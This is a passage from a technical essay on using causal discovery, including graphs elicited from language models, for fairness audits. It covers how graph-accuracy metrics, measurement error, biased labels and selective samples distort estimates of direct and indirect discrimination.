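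The total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. The higher figure equals the raw gap and applies when no variable confounds race and reoffending. The lower figure comes from an FCI graph in which both age and sex are confounders. The algorithms also gave different results for direct discrimination, since the PC and FCI graphs had an arrow from race to reoffending and the GES and SBCN graphs did not.

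The estimate of indirect discrimination changed sign when a single arrow was reversed. In PC's graph, it was 0.096 against non-white defendants if race affects both age and sex. Reversing only the arrow between race and age gave −0.064, a small effect in their favour, and reversing only the arrow between race and sex gave −0.018. PC had left both links undirected, so its output gave no basis for preferring any of these figures.

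Common sense rules out the arrows behind both 0.125 and 0.096, because race doesn't change anybody's age or sex. The association between race and these variables presumably reflects which people ended up in the records, as with sex and age in the Adult data. Treating age and sex as background variables is probably the best choice, and it gives the total of 0.050, less than half the raw gap. A language model could easily supply this kind of knowledge. But even with the best graph, these figures would not be evidence about a judge or a risk score, because the outcome is reoffending, not a decision about the defendant.

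On the Adult data, Binkytė and colleagues' estimates vary less in sign and more in how the effect is divided among causal paths. In GES's graph, the total effect of sex on income was 0.196 if sex affects age and 0.157 if age affects sex. In the PC and FCI graphs, the effect through age and marital status ranged from −0.003 to 0.184. The effect through education, which counts as explained, was as high as 0.132 in those graphs and as low as −0.027 in GES's. An auditor therefore could not tell how much of the income gap education explains.

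Binkytė and colleagues used seven variables and a fixed order in time, and none of their PC, FCI and GES graphs had a direct arrow from sex to income. That result seems to depend on the analysts' choices. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran the same three algorithms on Adult with a wider set of variables, including race and relationship, and both PC and GES connected sex directly to income. Two careful teams could apply the same algorithm to the same census records and disagree about whether direct discrimination exists.

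Zanna and colleagues distinguish between visible, absent and unresolved paths. In their PC graph, sex also affects income through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES produced a much sparser graph with no path from race to income. FCI left most links only partly directed, and its only fully directed path from a fairness-relevant attribute to income started at marital status. They argue that an auditor may write that a method found no path from race, but not that race has no effect. Somebody summarising a technical report for a manager can easily lose this distinction, and the zeros in the table of errors above show why it matters.

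In Zanna and Sano's March 2025 comparison on the Adult dataset, active scoring found almost no bias, and the methods also disagreed about the causal path by which bias reached the outcome. The figures below cover sex, race and age together.

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 3 | 401 | 0.2436 | 0.1457 | 0.3892 |
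| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.1989 | 0.1872 | 0.3861 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.2066 | 0.0075 | 0.2142 |
| Active scoring | 1 | 0 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0077 |
| Breadth-first search | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The totals range from 0.0001 to 0.389 on the same dataset. They add up effects of different attributes in different units, so it is safer to use them to compare the methods than to treat any total as the size of a bias. The graphs would still lead to very different audits. An auditor with PC's graph would look for bias in both pay decisions and mediators, since the effect divides almost equally between them. With GES's graph, 96% of the effect is direct, so the mediators seem hardly worth examining, and an auditor with the breadth-first graph would end the audit.

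The path counts give little support to Zanna and Sano's preference for sparse graphs, or to a preference for dense ones. Pairwise questions produced over twelve times as many indirect paths as PC but almost the same total effect. Breadth-first search produced more than twice as many indirect paths as GES, but its indirect effect was near zero.

### Mediators that become confounders

A medical audit shows the same problem with roles instead of single arrows. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of gender on death among 299 heart failure patients. They compared a graph drawn with a clinical expert to one learned by the FCI algorithm. The FCI graph shared only seven of the expert graph's 27 links.

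The direct effect changed from −6.88% under the expert's graph to +3.17% under FCI's, and the indirect effect changed from −4.48% to +5.03%. These reversals are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39%. Neither graph establishes that gender raises or lowers the risk of death. The standard deviations under FCI's graph were below 10%, but greater precision doesn't mean that the graph assigns the variables their correct roles.

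The change in roles is the firmer finding. In the expert's graph, ejection fraction, a measure of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was one of many mediators. In FCI's graph it was the only mediator, and every other covariate was classed as a confounder, even those for which FCI had found no links. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard, since it relies on one clinician and the literature and contains cycles.

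### The Alzheimer's study

Nagesh and colleagues' study of GoT-CD is the clearest test of whether a good graph gives a good verdict. GoT-CD generates whole graphs with a language model, merges them and edits the result. The study's reference graph for Alzheimer's disease has 11 variables and 19 arrows. In it, sex affects the score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a cognitive test, by only one route, sex → brain volume → score.

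They estimated the effects from 100 simulated records by adding up the effects along each path, and resampled the records 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the total effect. The verdict was positive or negative if the interval excluded zero, and "none" otherwise. With the reference graph, the total effect was −0.572 (95% interval −0.695 to −0.440), so the correct verdict was negative. The estimate from all 1,000 available records was −0.604, which suggests that the small sample did not distort this reference estimate much.

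Each of the three language-model methods ran five times with GPT-4o-mini. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows, so lower is better. The last four columns give the number of runs out of five.

| Method | Mean F1 | Mean SHD | True path present | No path at all | False direct arrow | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 0.586 | 17.8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
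| Breadth-first search | 0.653 | 13.0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GoT-CD | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

GoT-CD had the best average on both structural measures but gave the wrong verdict every time. Across the three methods, 12 of the 15 verdicts were wrong. Eleven of those were findings of no effect, and the other, from a run with pairwise questions, was a finding of an effect in the opposite direction.

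With five runs per method, chance could explain some of the ranking. GoT-CD's F1 score was 0.038 higher than that of breadth-first search, with an interval from −0.060 to 0.145, and the difference between zero and two correct verdicts is no more conclusive. The results therefore don't show that GoT-CD is worse at finding the path, though they do show that a method can score highest on graph structure without getting any verdicts right.

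Both of the breadth-first graphs that kept the true path also had a false direct arrow from sex to the score, which offset part of the effect. An auditor using either graph would have reached the correct verdict on the sign of the total effect but misidentified the paths that produced it.

GES, which learned its graph from the records, also reached the correct verdict, with a total effect of −0.843. But its graph had nine routes from sex to the score, and the absolute values of their effects added up to about seven times the reference effect. The true route had the wrong sign. The total was negative only because the errors partly cancelled, so any path-specific finding from this graph would have been unreliable. PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA found no effect.

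### Where the arrow from sex disappeared

Nagesh and colleagues kept the output of every step, so readers can trace the missing arrow. All 15 graphs that GoT-CD generated at the start of its five runs had at least one arrow out of sex, but only one had the arrow from sex to brain volume.

The merging step kept at least one arrow from sex in four of the five runs, and in one of those it kept the arrow from sex to brain volume. The editing step then deleted every arrow from sex in three of those four runs, including the one to brain volume. In all five final graphs, brain volume affected the score but sex did not affect brain volume.

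Four graphs therefore gave an effect of exactly zero. The fifth had a false direct arrow from sex to the score. The equation for the score also included brain volume, which carries the whole effect, so the estimate for the direct arrow was close to zero (0.053, with an interval that included zero). The same thing happens in the binary example. When A → C is missing and a false A → Y is added, the auditor compares people within grades and finds no difference.

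Most of the loss occurred when GPT-4o-mini generated the original graphs, under instructions to keep them sparse. In four of the five runs, the true path was already missing before the editing step. Editing removed the path in the fifth run, and it raised the average F1 on this graph only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691.

Nagesh and colleagues suggest three changes: a separate prompt about arrows out of protected attributes, a requirement to state a reason for deleting such an arrow during the edit, and a scoring penalty for graphs that isolate an attribute. The separate prompt seems the most promising, because it addresses the step where most of the loss occurred. The standard fairness model would also have prevented this omission, because it always includes such arrows. Nagesh and colleagues consider an omission easier to guard against than an invented arrow, because anyone can see that sex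 has no arrows, whereas a false direct arrow looks like any other. That is true if somebody looks at the graph, but not if the audit reports only the estimate.

The study covers one path in one simulated dataset. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and a current model might well include the arrow from sex to brain volume, but nobody could tell that from a higher F1 score alone.

### Why F1 cannot predict the verdict

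F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (arrows drawn + true arrows)

so every arrow counts equally. In the Alzheimer's graph, the effect of sex depends on a path of two arrows out of 19. A graph with the other 18 arrows right, no false ones and only sex → brain volume missing would have an F1 of 36/37, or 0.97, and an estimated effect of zero.

Conversely, a graph whose only arrow is a false one from sex directly to the score would have an F1 of zero but still give the correct total effect, provided that nothing in the reference graph causes sex. In that case, simply comparing the scores of the two sexes gives the total effect. An average over arrows cannot distinguish these cases, however many graphs a benchmark includes.

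SHD has the same weakness. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) illustrates it with a five-variable graph in which two causes both affect three outcomes. Adding a false arrow between two of the outcomes and reversing the arrow between the two causes each give an SHD of 1. The added arrow does not affect any estimate of a total effect in a large sample, but the reversed arrow can make eight of the 20 possible effects wrong.

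### Scoring graphs by the effects they imply

Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance (SID) counts these wrong effects. For p variables there are p(p − 1) ordered pairs of a cause i and a target j. For each pair, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the estimated graph has j as a direct cause of i, it implies that i has no effect on j. The pair counts as wrong if i does affect j in the true graph.
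2. Otherwise, take the direct causes of i in the estimated graph and adjust for them, meaning compare cases in which they have the same values.
3. Check in the true graph whether this adjustment is valid. It must block every non-causal connection between i and j, and it must not include any variable on a causal path from i to j or any effect of such a variable. If the adjustment fails this check, the pair counts as wrong.

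The SID is the number of wrong pairs, and computing it requires only the two graphs. It is zero exactly when the estimated graph contains every true arrow, even if it also contains extra ones. Peters and Bühlmann checked the SID on 20,000 pairs of random graphs with simulated linear data, and it always equalled the number of wrong causal effects.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In their simulations with 40 variables and 100 records, PC had the best SHD of the discovery methods but the worst SID, at least when each method was scored on the most favourable graph in its equivalence class. With five variables, random graphs had a better SID than the least favourable graph in PC's class in 77 of 100 trials, but a better SHD in only eight. PC evidently finds links more reliably than their directions, and causal effects depend on those directions.

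SID can miss an error that matters for fairness. If the estimated graph has no arrows into or out of the sensitive attribute, the attribute has no direct causes in that graph, so step 2 adjusts for nothing and compares the groups directly. If nothing causes the attribute in the true graph either, this comparison is valid and SID marks the pair as correct. SID would mark the pair of sex and test score as correct in GoT-CD's graphs without any arrow from sex, although Nagesh and colleagues' calculation along the paths gave zero.

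Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, offer versions without this blind spot. Their distances also count the pairs for which an analyst using the estimated graph would get the wrong formula for an effect, but they allow for different ways of using the graph:

- The parent version adjusts for the direct causes of i, and for graphs with every arrow directed it is the same as SID.
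- The ancestor version first checks whether any chain of arrows leads from i to j. If not, it takes the graph to imply no effect. If there is one, it adjusts for everything that directly or indirectly causes i.
- The Oset version makes the same check, then adjusts for the set of variables that gives the most precise estimate for a wide range of methods.

All three can run on chosen pairs alone, so a fairness benchmark could score only the effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome.

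The next table shows these measures for the first version of the marriage example, where the true graph is A → C → Y and the total effect is 0.12. The last two columns show whether the formula for the effect of A on Y is acceptable under each version.

| Estimated graph | F1 | SHD | SID, out of 6 | Total effect along its paths | Parent version | Ancestor version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y added | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | Right | Right |
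| A → C missing | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| C → Y missing | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| A → C reversed | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only A → Y | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | Right | Right |

Only the ancestor version matches the estimated total in every row. For an attribute that nothing causes, the ancestor version or the Oset version is the better choice.

Counting wrong pairs still ignores the size of the mistakes, so an effect that is wrong by a hundredth counts as much as one with the wrong sign. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) addresses this by using the records as well as the graphs. For each pair, its algorithm checks whether either graph has a path from cause to target and whether the adjustment from one graph is valid in the other. Where these checks show a conflict, it uses the records to compute a distance instead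 of adding 1, but errors in the records can then affect the score.

For partly directed graphs, Peters and Bühlmann give lower and upper bounds on the distance over the equivalence class, but these can be too far apart to be useful. If the true graph is a simple chain, the class contains both the correct graph, with a distance of zero, and the fully reversed chain, with the largest possible distance. Henckel and colleagues treat "this effect cannot be determined" as an answer that can be right or wrong. The answer counts as correct when the true equivalence class doesn't determine the effect either, which rewards algorithms for leaving a question open rather than guessing a direction.

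For an audit, the biggest gap in all these measures is that they concern only total effects. Adding false arrows to a correct graph doesn't worsen the score unless it creates a cycle, so a method that draws too many arrows can still score perfectly. Peters and Bühlmann propose reporting the difference in the number of arrows alongside SID, which reveals the excess but not whether one of the extra arrows runs directly from sex to pay. The last row of the table shows the same problem, since the total effect is right but all of it appears as direct discrimination when none of it is.

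To score direct effects, a benchmark would have to consider interventions on several variables at once, because a controlled direct effect fixes the mediators as well as the attribute. Henckel and colleagues explain that adjustment does not cover all such effects and that there is no method yet for verifying the alternative formulas. A benchmark for fairness audits therefore also has to check whether the graph contains the path the verdict depends on, and whether it contains a direct arrow that shouldn't be there.

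## Whether asking about names avoids the noise in the data

Mistakes in the records cannot change a graph that a language model draws from variable names alone. But the auditor still needs those records to estimate the effects, so the mistakes can affect the estimates.

### What can be wrong with the records

Random measurement errors affect numbers. A survey might list 38 working hours for one person and 43 for another when both work 40. Random label errors affect categories, as when a file lists a senior employee as junior. Neither kind of error depends on which group a person belongs to.

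Other labels are biased against a group, as when managers rate women's work below equally good work by men. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this "differential" error. Group membership can shift the recorded value up or down (the additive form) or change how closely the recorded value follows the true one (the multiplicative form).

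Records can also be incomplete. With a hidden common cause, a column is missing. With a selective sample, people are missing.

| Problem | Discovery from records | Graph from names alone | Effect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random measurement error | False links remain after adjusting for a noisy variable | No change | Error in a mediator makes indirect effects look direct |
| Random label errors | The same, and true links look weaker | No change | The same, and errors in the attribute or a yes-or-no outcome shrink effects |
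| Labels biased against a group | Can add or hide a link from the attribute | No change, but the name may hide the bias | Too high or too low |
| Hidden common cause | Can add links or misdirect them | Leaves it out if the prompt lists only recorded variables | Too high or too low |
| Selective sample | Can link unrelated variables | No change, but describes the population, not the sample | Too high or too low, sometimes with the wrong sign |

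A graph marked "no change" in the third column can still fail to fit the file. If a model draws marriage → grade → bonus, "grade" refers to a person's actual grade, but the file contains the grade that somebody typed in. A complete graph would also have an arrow from actual grade to recorded grade. Because recorded grade is on a side branch, adjusting for it only partly blocks the path through actual grade.

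### The right graph with one grade in ten wrong

In the firm with 500 married and 500 unmarried employees, marriage helps people get promoted, and seniors get a bonus 60% of the time and juniors 30%. Marriage (A) affects bonuses (Y) only through grade (C), so the correct graph is A → C → Y and the total effect of 0.12 is all indirect. Suppose the auditor has this graph, but the file gives the wrong grade for a random 10% of people.

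Of the 400 married seniors, the file lists 360 as senior. It also lists 10 of the 100 married juniors as senior, which makes 370. The number of bonuses among them is 360 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 219. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| | Recorded seniors | With a bonus | Recorded juniors | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 370 | 219 (59.2%) | 130 | 51 (39.2%) |
| Unmarried | 210 | 117 (55.7%) | 290 | 93 (32.1%) |

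Married people now seem to do better within each grade. The natural direct effect weights these differences by the recorded grades of unmarried people, of whom 42% are listed as senior and 58% as junior:

Natural direct effect = (219/370 − 117/210) × 0.42 + (51/130 − 93/290) × 0.58

= 0.0146 + 0.0415 ≈ 0.056

An auditor with a perfect graph would report that nearly half of the 0.12 gap is direct discrimination, although the true value is zero. Of the people listed as junior, 40 of the 130 who are married (31%) are really seniors, compared with 20 of the 290 who are unmarried (7%). Comparing people with the same recorded grade therefore compares groups with different mixes of actual grades.

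The indirect effect falls to 0.076 if the calculation uses the bonus rates of unmarried people and to 0.064 if it uses those of married people. With accurate records, both versions would give 0.12. The errors therefore also create a false interaction between marriage and grade.

If grade were a confounder instead, so that promotion made people more likely to marry, the true total effect would be zero. Adjusting for recorded grade would give

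(219/370 − 117/210) × 0.58 + (51/130 − 93/290) × 0.42 ≈ 0.050,

a false total effect.

Researchers who study mediation know this problem. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that misclassifying a mediator may lead researchers to underestimate the indirect effect and so overestimate the direct one, though it notes that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele considers this only a potential problem with simple solutions. *The trouble with triples* explains that measurement error, unlike causal variation, does not pass from one variable to the next, so ignoring it can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether an effect is wholly or partly mediated. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, this source of bias is discussed much less than confounding.

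The simple solutions need information that the file does not contain. A second firm with error-free records and a real direct effect of 0.056 could have the same table. The two firms would then have the same names, graph and data, but only one would directly discriminate.

Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, gives a similar example with numerical variables. X and Y each have a covariance of 0.3 with a noisy variable Z, and a covariance of 0.18 with each other. All three have a variance of 1. If error makes up half the variance of Z, the covariance between X and Y after adjusting for the true Z is

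0.18 − 0.3²/0.5 = 0.

If error makes up only a quarter, it is

0.18 − 0.3²/0.75 = 0.06.

The observed data are identical in both cases, but X and Y are conditionally independent in only one of them.

### A larger file can give a worse graph

These errors harm discovery from records in a way that a graph from names avoids. With accurate grades, PC would correctly remove the link between marriage and bonuses, because the two are independent within each grade. With the recorded grades, the result depends on the number of records. For 1,000 people in exactly the proportions above, the usual chi-squared statistic is about 2.7, well below the 5% threshold of 6.0, so PC would still remove the link. For 10,000 people, the statistic is 27 and PC would keep the false link, because the additional records make the test sensitive enough to detect the dependence that the errors created.

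In an example from *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018), independence tests on 100 records gave conflicting results once error made up about a quarter of a variable's total variance. Such errors can lead an algorithm to delete, insert or reverse arrows. Algorithms that don't rely on these tests have trouble too. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points out that LiNGAM's assumption of independent noise generally fails for variables measured with error.

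Some algorithms try to recover the graph of the true variables instead. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) does this for linear equations with non-Gaussian noise. An auditor whose data fit those assumptions could use such an algorithm without a language model, but the assumptions are hard to defend when most of the variables are categorical, such as sex, occupation and marital status.

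Random error does less harm to tests that don't adjust for other variables. Sajadi shows that adding independent errors to two independent variables cannot make them dependent. A false link between marriage and grade, for example, therefore needs another explanation, such as chance, a selective sample or correlated errors. If one office keeps careful records and another guesses both marital status and grade, the two columns can be associated even when the true values are not.

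### Errors in the attribute or the outcome

Random errors in a mediator can make a fair decision look discriminatory, whereas random errors in the sensitive attribute tend to make discrimination look smaller. If the firm recorded grades correctly but marital status wrongly for 10% of people, the total effect would fall from 0.12 to 0.096, because 10% of each recorded group would belong to the other group. The direct effect would stay at zero. If marriage also directly raised the chance of a bonus by 0.10, the same errors would lower the total effect from 0.22 to 0.176 and the direct effect from 0.10 to 0.074.

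Random errors in the outcome distort an audit of yes-or-no decisions more than an audit of pay. If 10% of people who received a bonus were recorded as not receiving one, and vice versa, the 0.12 gap would also shrink to 0.096. But if errors in recorded pay average zero in every group, they make the estimated averages less precise without biasing them.

### Labels biased against a group

Suppose the firm's bonus file omits a tenth of the bonuses that unmarried people received. Their recorded bonus rate falls from 60% to 54% among seniors and from 30% to 27% among juniors. An auditor would find a false direct effect of

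0.06 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.042

in favour of married people, and the total gap would grow to 0.162. Omitting married people's bonuses instead would make marriage look like a disadvantage within each grade and would reduce the total gap.

Whether bias in a label counts as an error depends on how the audit uses the label. If the audit is about how managers write performance reviews, lower scores for equally good work are the discrimination it should find. If the audit uses those scores to measure performance, the bias can conceal discrimination. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that trains a hiring system to predict review scores and then checks it for fairness against the same scores. The system can pass the check while reproducing the reviewers' bias.

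A graph drawn from column names offers little protection here. A language model will probably take a column called "performance" to mean how well people work, and an arrow from performance to promotion would then look like a legitimate route. If the column were called "manager's rating", the model might add an arrow from sex to the rating. To choose the right name, the auditor has to know how the firm produced the scores.

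Biased data can also hide the arrows an audit needs. In *A Bias Injection Technique to Assess the Resilience of Causal Discovery Methods*, Cinquini, Makhlouf and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic data from a known graph and injected controlled amounts of bias while preserving the graph's causal relationships. They also varied the cut-off that turned the outcome into a yes-or-no decision. Even moderate bias could lead discovery methods to miss arrows, particularly those from sensitive attributes to decisions. This is a good reason to get those arrows from somewhere other than the records, but it doesn't show that a language model would supply the right ones, and the audit would still estimate the effects from the biased data.

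### Missing causes and missing people

A hidden common cause can distort an estimate in the opposite direction from a noisy mediator. For example, unrecorded ability can make the firm appear to penalise marriage. Suppose half of each group has high ability. The firm promotes all married people with high ability and 60% of other married people, but only 70% of unmarried people with high ability and 10% of other unmarried people. The promotion rates are the same as before, 80% for married people and 40% for unmarried people. High ability and seniority each add 20 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, and marriage has no direct effect.

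Among seniors, 62.5% of married people and 87.5% of unmarried people are able. Among juniors, none of the married people and 25% of the unmarried people are. In both grades, the able share is 25 percentage points lower for married people, which lowers their bonus rate by 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If some grades in the file were also wrong, the two mistakes could partly cancel and give an estimate near zero by coincidence.

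Language models could help with this problem, because a prompt can ask for causes missing from the file. But the elicitation methods that auditors would use mostly list the recorded columns and ask for arrows among them. If a model named ability as a missing cause, the auditor would still have no measure of it, but would know that the direct effect may be biased.

Selective samples can reverse a result. Suppose the bonus file covers only current staff, and 145 of the 290 unmarried people who got no bonus have left the firm, while all 210 who got one have stayed. The bonus rate for unmarried people in the file is now 210/355 = 59%, compared with 54% for married people. The firm appears to favour unmarried people, although their true bonus rate is 12 points lower than that of married people.

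A names-only graph has the advantage in such a sample of not including an arrow from sex to age merely because the two are associated in the data, as they are in Adult. But the graph describes people in general, so an auditor using it would probably estimate effects as if nobody were missing from the sample.

How much selection matters depends on the decision under audit. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers studies of people the police have already arrested. Discrimination may have influenced those arrests, which could corrupt the estimates. The paper argues that analysts can still estimate an important measure of discrimination if they define it carefully and consider when events happen. For a prosecutor's decision, for instance, the comparison begins after the arrest, so the estimate would cover discrimination by the prosecutor but not by the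 police. Arrested people of different races must still be comparable given what the records contain, which the paper says may be approximately true in some settings.

Fawkes and colleagues raise the same issue about hiring. A firm that has long rejected women may receive few applications from them, so its hiring can look fair when hires are compared with applicants. They also describe a problem that can arise even when the records are accurate and complete. If a bank charges one group higher interest, members of that group become more likely to default, and those defaults then seem to justify refusing them loans. An elicited graph can represent this only if the interest rate is one of its variables.

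### How common these problems are

Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They found that 69% had outcome labels that were only a stand-in for the outcome of interest, 85% had selective samples, and 85% had policies like the bank's interest rates. Every dataset had at least one of these problems.

They then calculated how wrong a fairness check could be. For the Adult data, they used a predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the data were compatible with the largest violation the measure allows, so the check was uninformative.

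This is a worst case, in which errors and missing people fall wherever they do the most damage. Random errors would usually do much less. Fawkes and colleagues' main results also concern rates rather than effects along causal routes. Comparing rates of positive decisions was the most robust check, partly because it doesn't use the true outcome. An audit of who gets a loan should therefore be less fragile than an audit of whether the bank predicts repayment equally well for everyone.

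### What "robust to noise" means in the Adult-based benchmark

Zanna and Sano added three kinds of disturbance to their benchmark. They added Gaussian error to every numerical variable, with a standard deviation one tenth of the variable's own. They randomly switched 5% of the entries in every categorical variable, including sex, race and income, to another category. They also included a hidden variable, representing social advantage, that influenced years of education, capital gain, working hours and income.

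The numerical error is only about 1% of each variable's total variance, but the label errors matter more. Two-thirds of the people in the benchmark are men, so when 5% of the entries for sex are changed, almost one in ten of the people recorded as women is a man. This alone would shrink the measured income gap between the sexes by about 12%, and the errors in income would shrink the remaining gap by 10%.

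Zanna and Sano present the noise as a test of robustness, but they report results for only this one noise setting. Their four datasets have the same number of errors in different places. Their appendix includes rules for generating clean data, but they report no accuracy scores on it for any method. The small variation between seeds shows that another draw of the same noise changes the results little, but not how much the noise reduces accuracy or what would happen if 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

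This evidence shows that active scoring is "robust to noise" only in the sense that it had the best F1 score at one noise level. Its lead over the data-driven algorithms could have been as large without any noise, especially since many of the benchmark's arrows are almost undetectable even in perfect records. Noise in the records can't affect the graphs produced by pairwise questions or by breadth-first search without data, because the prompts never include the records. Active scoring uses the noisy records to choose its questions, so its robustness still needs to be tested.

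Noise may have distorted the effect estimates. The direct effect in all three prompted graphs was 17% below that in the reference graph. Random errors in sex and race would account for about 14%, and errors in income for more. The hidden variable or a difference between the datasets could also be responsible. Estimating the effects with the reference graph on both clean and noisy data would show whether noise is the cause, and how much of an audit's error remains when the graph is perfect.

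A better experiment would run every method on the same data with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, and report the accuracy of the graphs and of the effect estimates separately. Names-only graphs should be equally accurate at every error rate, apart from random variation in the model's answers, while their effect estimates get worse. If active scoring's graphs also stayed accurate as errors increased, it would be fair to call the method robust.

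### When adding data made the graph worse

If records are unreliable, leaving them out may give a better graph. Nagesh and colleagues tested GoT-CD with names only and in its hybrid mode, which also used 100 records per dataset. The table gives F1 scores for single runs and the average for the repeated names-only runs.

| Graph | Names only, single run | Names only, average | With data, single run |
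|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.222 | 0.298 | 0.326 |
| Asia | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.571 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.757 | 0.691 | 0.562 |

The data helped on one graph and hurt on two. Nagesh and colleagues conclude that data help only where the model's prior knowledge is weak. The correlations that Jiralerspong and colleagues added to their prompts likewise helped on the Child graph but not on the Asia graph.

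The case is less clear when the comparison uses averages. The gain on Child shrinks from 0.104 to 0.028, and the loss on Asia shrinks from 0.179 to 0.087. Each graph had only one hybrid run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about noisy records, because the simulated data had no added errors. The problem was more likely the small sample and, for Asia, perhaps also a score designed for Gaussian variables, since Asia's variables are all yes-or-no. The hybrid might do much better with 10,000 accurate records, but if those records were inaccurate, it could add false links with high confidence, as PC would for the married and unmarried employees.

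### Correcting for known error rates

An auditor who knows how often the records are wrong can often undo the damage. If a fraction e of grades is wrong in both directions, the true number of seniors in any group is

[(1 − e) × recorded seniors − e × recorded juniors] / (1 − 2e).

With an error rate of 10%, the correction gives (0.9 × 219 − 0.1 × 51) / 0.8 = 240 for married seniors with a bonus, which is the true number. For all married seniors, it gives (0.9 × 370 − 0.1 × 130) / 0.8 = 400. Their corrected bonus rate is 240/400 = 60%. Doing the same for the other groups recovers the original table and removes the false direct effect.

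The correction is only as good as the error rate. Applied to the same records, different assumptions give:

| Assumed error rate | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | −0.069 |

Some false discrimination against unmarried people remains if the assumed error rate is too low, and false discrimination against married people appears if it is too high. The file rules out only error rates above about 19%, because these would imply a negative number of married juniors with a bonus. Without outside information, the direct effect could be anything from −0.19 to 0.056. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* also derives a limit on the error from the observed data.

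The auditor can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of grades against a better source, such as employment contracts. Checking 200 contracts would reveal about 20 wrong grades, which puts the rate between roughly 7% and 15%. That range is too wide to show whether the direct effect is positive or negative, so at a firm of this size it would make more sense to check all 1,000 contracts. The auditor should also compare error rates for married and unmarried people, because if the rates differ, the formula needs a separate one for each group.

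Repeated measurements can also be used to estimate the error. Suppose payroll and the personnel department record grades independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time. They will disagree about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of people, and an auditor can calculate the 10% error rate from that figure. For numerical variables, half the average squared difference between two independent readings gives the variance of the error. Neither calculation works if one department copied its records from the other, because both would then have the same mistakes.

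When nobody can check the records, the auditor has to try several plausible error rates. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* describes how Jackson and colleagues did this in a study of antipsychotic drugs, deaths and the medical events that might explain a difference in mortality. They assumed that every recorded event was real but that the records contained only 25% to 75% of the real events, with separate rates for patients who survived and patients who died. For some events, the correction increased the share of the mortality difference that the event explained, and the increase was larger when the assumed recording was worse. The rate for survivors appeared to matter more than the rate for those who died, so investigators have reason to check survivors' records first.

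### Reporting bounds

Fawkes and colleagues turn this approach into a general procedure. The auditor represents the suspected problem as a causal graph, sets a limit on the problem's size, such as 5% wrong labels, and then computes the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. Extra assumptions narrow the range. In the COMPAS data, for example, the outcome is recorded reoffending. Assuming that all errors come from people who reoffended without getting caught gives different bounds from assuming that they all come from false convictions. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

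Sajadi applies the same idea to discovery. The auditor first sets an upper limit on the noise using calibration, repeated measurements or a checked subsample. The method then calculates the largest false association that this much noise could produce, and adds a link only if the observed association exceeds that threshold. This greatly reduced the number of false links in Sajadi's simulations. However, the method misses real links too weak to exceed the threshold, and it loses power as the number of variables to adjust for grows. An auditor would therefore get few definite answers about direct discrimination from a file with many noisy mediators.

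Hidden common causes call for bounds of their own, since no error rate in the recorded columns describes them.

For the firm in the example, an auditor who knew only that between 5% and 15% of grades were wrong would have to report a direct effect between −0.069 and 0.035. That range supports no finding of direct discrimination either way. The total effect of 0.12 doesn't depend on the recorded grades, provided that marriage affects grade and not the reverse. The auditor could still report that marriage raises the chance of a bonus, without saying whether it does so through promotion.

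## What interventions such a graph can support

An auditor needs to know whether marriage affects bonuses directly or through promotion before telling the firm what to change. The firm should change how it awards bonuses if the effect is direct, or how it promotes people if the effect runs through promotion. An unmarried employee may instead want to know how to get a bonus next year. Each of these interventions depends on a different part of the causal graph.

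| Intervention | What must be right | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the decision rule so that a route no longer influences it | Which of the rule's inputs the sensitive attribute affects | The causes of the outcome that the rule predicts |
| Changing a mediator by policy, such as training or pay bands | That the mediator causes the outcome, and that the auditor can adjust for their common causes | The reason why the groups differ in the mediator |
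| Advising one person what to change | All effects of the change, and the equations behind them | The arrows among variables that the change does not affect |

### Changing the decision rule

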